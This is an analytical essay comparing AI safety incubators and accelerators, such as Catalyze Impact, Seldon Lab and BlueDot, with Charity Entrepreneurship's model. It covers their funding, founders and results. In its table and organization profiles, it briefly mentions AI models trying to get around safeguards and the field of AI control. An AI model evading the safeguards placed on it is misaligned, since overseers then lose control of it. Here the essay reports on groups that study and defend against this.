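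Starting a new organization makes the most sense when nobody is working on the problem, or when the work has to be independent. For example, Coefficient Giving wants more specialized outside auditors, and an AI company's own safety team can't do that job. People who want to start another interpretability team should probably join an existing group by default. Coefficient Giving advises founders to talk first to the people already working on their problem, and invites them to propose a new team inside an existing organization if that makes more sense. An incubator for technical research could do the same and count such a team as a success, although its donors would have to accept fewer new organizations.

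## AI safety incubators founded since 2023 and their results

Among the AI safety incubators started since 2023, Catalyze Impact borrowed the most from CE's model. Its *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program*, which invited potential founders to register their interest, described the planned pilot as "similar to Charity Entrepreneurship's program". Catalyze kept the selected cohort, short projects with potential co-founders, mentors and group of seed donors, but left out the research into ideas, so founders would bring their own idea or join someone who had one.

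### A $635,000 plan and a smaller pilot

In 2023 Catalyze Impact asked for $635,000 to run a program for up to 20 people, with one month online and two in London. It wanted at least eight researchers, each with a good academic or engineering record and a promising proposal, and at least eight entrepreneurs with about two years' project management experience. Catalyze planned to shortlist the proposals and show them to a panel of experts with differing views. The panel could only compare ideas that applicants submitted, whereas AIM compares hundreds of ideas before it has any founders.

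Accommodation and stipends would have taken almost half the money. Catalyze thought it could run a smaller program for $260,000, but by mid-2024 it had raised only about $130,000 and was planning a reduced program. Ryan Kidd of MATS, an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, had given it $15,000 to keep going. He saw nobody else preparing to run such an incubator, but worried that two of Catalyze's three team members had little experience of building organizations. He also thought there might not be enough senior researchers to lead many new groups, and recommended a small trial first.

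Joe, a commenter on Catalyze Impact's invitation, agreed that the world would be better with many more good AI safety organizations, but didn't think this was much of an argument for an incubator. Joe argued that making it easier to start organizations mostly helps those that are easiest to start, which are usually not the most neglected, and expected the most useful ones to be among the hardest to create. Joe also thought that founders who were still looking for an approach would need at least two years of guaranteed funding.

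Another commenter, who believed that all the leading AI companies had begun as attempts to make AI safe, asked how Catalyze would avoid creating the next one. A third disputed that history. Catalyze planned to choose founders who cared strongly about safety and to help them write charters that would make it legally harder to change course.

The pilot ran from November 2024 to early 2025. According to Catalyze Impact's call for applicants, participants would work online on projects with possible co-founders while developing their plans. Each participant would then decide whether to commit to a partner, and Catalyze would decide whether the pair should continue to London. CE tests co-founders in much the same way, but its participants use the projects to find out which researched idea suits them, while Catalyze's participants already had a plan.

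Catalyze Impact also accepted companies, so it needed investors as well as donors. It opened a seed funding circle to people and organizations able to donate at least $15,000 a year, and a separate network to those able to invest at least $20,000. The circle considers three to six proposals per round, about twice a year. Catalyze thought that $50,000 to $300,000 could get a nonprofit started. Members of the circle can leave funding decisions to independent experts, whereas most members of CE's Seed Network have to trust AIM's judgment. The experts' review is a useful extra check, provided that they didn't also help to choose the participants.

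### What the founders planned

More than 200 people applied, and 11 organizations took part. Catalyze Impact introduced them with their plans and the money they wanted.

| Organization | Planned work | Founders listed | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Testing safeguards against AI models that try to get around them | 2 | $400,000 |
| An unnamed company | AI agents that do safety research | 1 | $400,000 |
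| TamperSec | Tamper-detecting boxes for AI hardware | 1 | Up to $2 million |
| Netholabs | Computer models of whole brains, starting with mice | 3 | Investment, amount not given |
| More Light | Protection for AI company insiders who speak up | 1 | About $700,000 |
| Lyra Research | AI agents that do safety research | 1 | $100,000 |
| Luthien | Software for keeping untrusted AI models under control | 1 | $500,000 |
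| Live Theory | Research methods and theories that adapt to their context | 1 | $100,000–$500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Tests of AI agents that run for days or weeks | 1 | $50,000–$200,000 |
| Aintelope | Safety mechanisms modeled on brains and social behavior | 2 | 475,000 (currency not given) |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for employees of AI companies | 2 | $264,000 |

The list gives Joe's prediction some support. Two organizations wanted to automate safety research. Another two, Wiser Human and Luthien, worked on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to do harm, which Redwood Research had already developed as a field. But TamperSec had few competitors in building its boxes, and Netholabs had few in recording the brains of freely moving mice. Some of these ideas may be neglected because they are unpromising, and a program that lets founders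 choose their own ideas has to rely on its selection panel to notice.

Co-founder matching was one of the program's main purposes, but seven of the 11 organizations listed a single founder, whereas CE's charities usually have two. Catalyze's 2023 target was for at least 60% of participants to find a co-founder through the program and still be working with them four months after it ended. Nine of the 16 founders on the list (56%) had a co-founder, but some of them may have met before the program, and the list leaves out anyone who dropped out.

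Some organizations were also well under way before Catalyze helped them. TamperSec's founder, Jonathan Happel, had been working on it full-time since September 2024, two months before the pilot began, and had already built two versions of the hardware. Netholabs planned to open its third animal research facility. For these two, Catalyze was closer to an accelerator than an incubator. The introduction described the 11 as organizations that had "participated in" the program, but a September 2025 job advertisement described them all as "incubated" by Catalyze Impact.

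### From plans to funding, and one failure

In 2025, Catalyze Impact reported that its funding circle had given almost $190,000 to Luthien, $110,000 to a new group called Coordinal Research, and $15,000 to Wiser Human. These first published grants total about $315,000, while the organizations in the table wanted at least $5 million between them. Catalyze chose these three as promising examples, so the circle may have funded others.

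**Coordinal** was the pilot's clearest success in matching founders and later its clearest failure. Ronak Mehta of Lyra Research and Jacques Thibodeau, who had founded the unnamed company, joined the pilot with almost the same idea and started Coordinal together. They planned a system that would take a one-sentence request, such as to repeat a published experiment with one change, then write the code, run the experiment and return a report. Mehta credited the program's mentoring and co-founder matching, and couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze.

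In *Coordinal*, Mehta (2026) announced in May 2026 that the organization had failed after trying to do "too much with too little". Mehta still thought it would be good for AI to speed up safety research before other AI research, but Coordinal's approach to this hadn't worked. If Mehta's earlier statement is right, Catalyze deserves full credit for Coordinal's existence, but Coordinal turned out to be worth much less than hoped. The founders' experience and the software they wrote may still be useful to others.

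**Luthien** has lasted longer. Its founder, Jai Dhyani, had worked as a machine learning engineer at large technology companies for over a decade, and had more than a year's funding within three months of leaving the program. Luthien began as a nonprofit but had presumably become a company or set one up by April 2026, when it was due to present at the demo day of Seldon Lab, which runs an accelerator for companies. Dhyani had also trained at MATS, and Luthien had a grant from another AI safety fund, so at least four organizations could count it among their results.

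**TamperSec** makes a secure box that fits around existing AI servers. The box holds a secret key and deletes it if anyone interferes with the hardware, even at a microscopic scale. An inspector could then confirm remotely that chips still comply with a treaty, if governments ever sign one that needs this technology. Coefficient Giving has since listed technology for checking AI treaties among the gaps it wants founders to fill. TamperSec hoped to have a product ready for sale in 2025 and planned to have outside experts test it first by attacking it.

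**Wiser Human** wanted to show senior managers real examples of models getting past the safeguards they relied on. It received $15,000, less than 4% of what it sought and less than a third of the minimum Catalyze had thought a nonprofit needed to start. Co-founder Francesca Gomez still valued the program, partly because the founders later used material they had produced there to apply for larger grants.

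**More Light** would be the hardest of these to evaluate, because it can't publish much about the people it protects without endangering them, and nobody can count the threats it prevents. It said it was already protecting someone in a dispute with a leading AI company, along with witnesses who had faced intimidation and cyberattacks. It defined success as no further harm to insiders and legal pressure that leads to real reform.

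The AI Leadership Collective seems to have changed its plan. By 2025, its co-founder Cecilia Callas was describing a seed-funded AI safety communications project instead of fellowships.

Catalyze has grown slowly since the pilot. Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, a March 2026 copy of Catalyze's own program page, reports a total of about 15 organizations, most of which have raised six or seven figures. So at least eight have raised $100,000 or more, which is a respectable result. Catalyze's 2023 target was for 30% of its organizations to raise over $1 million within a year, but these figures don't show whether it met that target or which organizations are still operating.

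In September 2025 Catalyze planned to run several programs a year from 2026 and was advertising for its second or third employee, who might later become a co-founder. By March 2026 it was concentrating on individual support for founders, which may suit experienced people better than a course. Catalyze, the incubator most like CE, had therefore moved away from the cohort, one of the main features it had borrowed from CE.

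### The claim of 11 months

Catalyze Impact's best-known result comes from its 2025 update on its first grants, in which it reported that participants in its pilot "estimated it accelerated their founding journey by ~11 months total on average". Catalyze didn't say how many people answered or how it had worded the question. In the later job advertisement, the claim was that the program had either enabled the founding of an organization or sped it up by an average of 11 months.

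The average seems to cover everyone in the first version, but in the second it seems to cover only founders who would have gone ahead anyway, leaving out an unknown number who wouldn't have founded anything. Catalyze would deserve much more credit in the second case.

An 11-month gain is also hard for founders to judge, because they have to imagine how long it would have taken to find a partner, a plan and a first grant without help. They were also answering people they had just spent several months with. The estimate could still be right, since someone with no contacts among funders could easily take a year longer. But the value of an earlier start depends on the work it brings forward, and for Coordinal the main effect was that it failed sooner.

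The update reports that after the online phase, 66% of participants rated their time in the program as at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. After the London phase, 85% did. Meeting in person may have been much better, but the share could also have risen because only some participants went on to London, and those who didn't were probably less satisfied. If 22% of the original group left and all of them had given low ratings, the share would have risen from 66% to 85% without anyone changing their rating.

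The pilot seems to have been cheap. If it cost roughly the $130,000 that Catalyze had raised by mid-2024, each of the 11 organizations cost about $12,000, compared with the $155,000 to $280,000 that AIM probably spends to launch a charity. But Catalyze may have raised more before the pilot began, and AIM's figure includes months of research. Helping a founder who already has a prototype is also much cheaper than starting an organization from nothing.

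### Companies, and a test lasting five days

Seldon Lab works only with companies that make AI safer or more secure. It reports that the companies in its first group, including Andon Labs and Lucid Computing, raised a total of more than $10 million and won contracts with Anthropic and xAI. For its second group, which met in San Francisco from January to April 2026, Seldon offered to invest up to $500,000 per startup, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*. Six teams in that group completed the program. Seldon publishes a list of the kinds of company it wants, such as ones that control access to computing power or insure against AI risks, but founders choose their own ideas and form their own teams.

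Charbel-Raphael Segerie, a commenter on Seldon's funding page, asked what difference it had made to the first group. Co-founder Esben Kran's answer was more specific than most in this field:

- Seldon had caused at least $565,000 of direct investment in the companies.
- One of them, Workshop Labs, had independently said that Seldon led to its successful funding round.
- Seldon had kept out an investor who, Kran thought, might have had a 40% chance of ruining a company's mission within two years.
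- It had helped companies become public benefit corporations, which write a social purpose into their legal documents.

The $565,000 is less than 6% of the $10 million the companies raised. Seldon may also deserve credit for Workshop Labs' round, but Kran didn't say how large it was. Kran conceded that Seldon had less influence on the companies' strategy, because their founders had strong opinions that were usually right. That is a reasonable account of what an accelerator does for good companies, and it implies that the founders deserve the credit for raising most of the money.

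The sales show that AI companies find the products useful, which is more than most new nonprofits can show after a year, but they don't show that the products prevent harm. Seldon says that drift away from safety-critical problems is one of the main ways it could fail, and its investors would have little financial reason to object if a company drifted towards a larger market.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has shortened the incubator format the most. At its *Incubator Week*, pairs work on a real problem for five days in San Francisco and then ask for up to $200,000 in grants. Participants need to know the field but don't need to arrive with an idea. BlueDot pays $2,000 for each successful referral.

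Participants in BlueDot's program usually bring their own partner, because BlueDot thinks most people already know someone suitable. CE mostly matches strangers. Friends will know more about each other's habits than strangers can learn in a few weeks, but they may have similar skills and be reluctant to admit that a plan is bad. The short format lets people keep their jobs while they find out whether they should found an organization, so a failed test displaces five days of useful work instead of two months.

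BlueDot reports that 50 participants have raised more than $10 million from outside funders. An earlier listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board gave a total of over $500,000 after three cohorts, with 11 companies. BlueDot doesn't break the total down, so one or two large grants could explain most of the 20-fold increase. Money from outside funders is better evidence than BlueDot's own grants would be, but it shows only that funders liked the plans.

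### Residencies in Berkeley

Kairos, which trains people for AI safety careers, and Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, began the Generator Residency for generalists in 2026. They argued in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* that the field was short of people who could run programs and organizations, because ambitious junior people had more obvious routes into research. The residency lasts three months and offers $6,000 a month, housing, travel and money for projects, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board.

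Kairos and Constellation's *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first cohort. The stipends alone would come to $486,000 for 27 people, more than enough to run the smaller version of Catalyze's original plan. Few residents were founding a lasting organization. Some worked as assistants to the heads of existing or new groups, while others ran workshops or helped university societies. One pair planned an eight-day course in Washington for technical people who might move into policy. Another resident helped organize a weekend for 40 leading debaters to learn about AI safety.

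Many of these projects find, train or place more people for the field. Their value depends on what those people go on to do, so they will take longer to judge than a tool or a test. One resident was helping Constellation's incubator and MATS's new track for founders. The residency may well be a good way to train future founders, but its output so far isn't comparable to CE's 50 charities.

Constellation's Founders Residency, which will run from January 11 to July 2, 2027, is closer to an accelerator than an incubator. It will give three to six teams desks in Berkeley, an adviser from its staff and introductions to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more. It has no curriculum, provides no funding and takes no equity. Founders must already have decided what to build. Constellation believes that people exploring ideas already have plenty of support, and that small teams with an idea need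 colleagues and candid feedback more than money.

Kairos disagrees in part. It sees a gap for nontechnical projects led by people who know the field well, and plans to open its own incubator, Kairos Labs, in early 2027. It can afford this because Coefficient Giving has given it $50 million for two years. For comparison, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $168 million as the total of its 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and 12 when it announced the grant. One commenter worried that it was starting too many things at once and overestimating how easily it could tell whether each was working.

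Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders directly. For Project Tailwind, it has started a talent scouts program, offers a bounty for successful referrals, and is working with other organizations to hold pitch days and workshops. A founder could therefore attend a course, join an incubator, and get a seed grant, all with money from the same funder.

### Who else starts with the idea?

CE's most distinctive practice, choosing the idea before the founder, is rare among these programs. The nearest match in LessWrong's *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*, a directory of programs and funders, is Atlas Computing. It looks for problems that nobody has taken responsibility for, identifies the people involved, drafts milestones, finds early funders and then recruits an expert to take over, whereas CE would usually accept a capable generalist.

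The same directory lists Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit with its own venture capital fund. It starts new projects and makes grants and investments, so it can keep supporting a good founder for years. The Talos Network is testing a program to fund and support new AI policy organizations across Europe, where it thinks too few groups work on advanced AI. Policy groups are the closest to CE's own successes, so whether Talos supplies researched ideas or leaves them to the founders is worth checking.

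The table compares CE with the programs that have published their terms. For Catalyze, it describes the pilot.

| Program | Who supplies the idea | Finding a co-founder | Length | Money | Legal form | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | Usually AIM's researchers | Short projects with several people | About two months | Seed grants of $150,000–$190,000 | Charity | About 50 charities, nine funded by GiveWell by March 2025 |
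| Catalyze Impact | Founders | Short projects online | About three months | Roughly $50,000–$300,000 in donations, or investment | Either | 11 organizations, one known failure |
| Seldon Lab | Founders, from a list of wanted areas | Before the program | Three months | Up to $500,000 in investment | Company | Over $10 million raised by the first group |
| BlueDot Incubator Week | Founders, with BlueDot's help | Before the program | Five days | Up to $200,000 in grants | Either | 50 participants, over $10 million raised |
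| Generator Residency | Residents | Optional | Three months | $6,000 a month, housing and project budgets | Mostly projects | 27 residents |
| Constellation Founders Residency | Founders | Before the program, if at all | Six months | None directly | Either | Starts in January 2027 |

Many of these programs have cohorts, mentors and pitches to funders, but those features don't show that they copied CE, because startup programs used them long before CE did. CE itself modeled its founder training on Y Combinator. Catalyze is the only program here with documented influence from CE, both in its own description of the program and through Alexandra Bos, who had been through CE's selection process.

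Seldon's documented connections are to startups. It raises money with Y Combinator's standard investment contract, invited a former Y Combinator president to speak at its demo day, and has Eric Ries, who wrote *The Lean Startup*, as an adviser. Kairos named Catalyze, BlueDot and Halcyon as existing incubators when it explained the gap it wanted to fill, and didn't mention CE. Constellation justifies its residency with research on why companies in the same industry benefit from being close together. The success or failure of most of these programs would therefore be very weak evidence about CE's method.

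### How soon could anyone tell?

Catalyze's pilot ended less than two years ago, and Seldon's second group finished in April 2026. LEEP could test paint for lead in a laboratory, and it still needed three years to show that the paint on sale in Malawi had changed. At that pace, an AI safety group from Catalyze's pilot would have its first good evidence in early 2028, provided it could find an outcome as clearly measurable as lead.

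Survival rates also can't yet be used to tell good programs from bad ones. The pilot produced ten organizations, counting Lyra and the unnamed company it joined forces with as one. Kagel says about a quarter of CE's charities close within two years. Even if Coordinal turned out to be the pilot's only closure, a program with CE's closure rate would have one closure or none among ten organizations about 24% of the time, assuming the organizations fail independently.

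Most of the programs therefore report money raised, and funding is easier to find now than it was in 2023. The totals also overlap. Luthien appears in the results of both Catalyze and Seldon. TamperSec lists Catalyze, Impact Academy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a program run by the startup investor Entrepreneur First as supporters, so adding up the claims of all four would count it four times.

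Catalyze's 2023 plan called for at least four papers at leading machine learning conferences within two years, which for the pilot means by early 2027. Papers are an imperfect measure of safety research and a poor one for TamperSec or More Light, but anyone can count them. Catalyze could also find out what happened to the people who finished the online phase but didn't go on to London. They had passed the same initial selection, so their outcomes would be a better comparison than the founders' guesses about what they would have done without the program.
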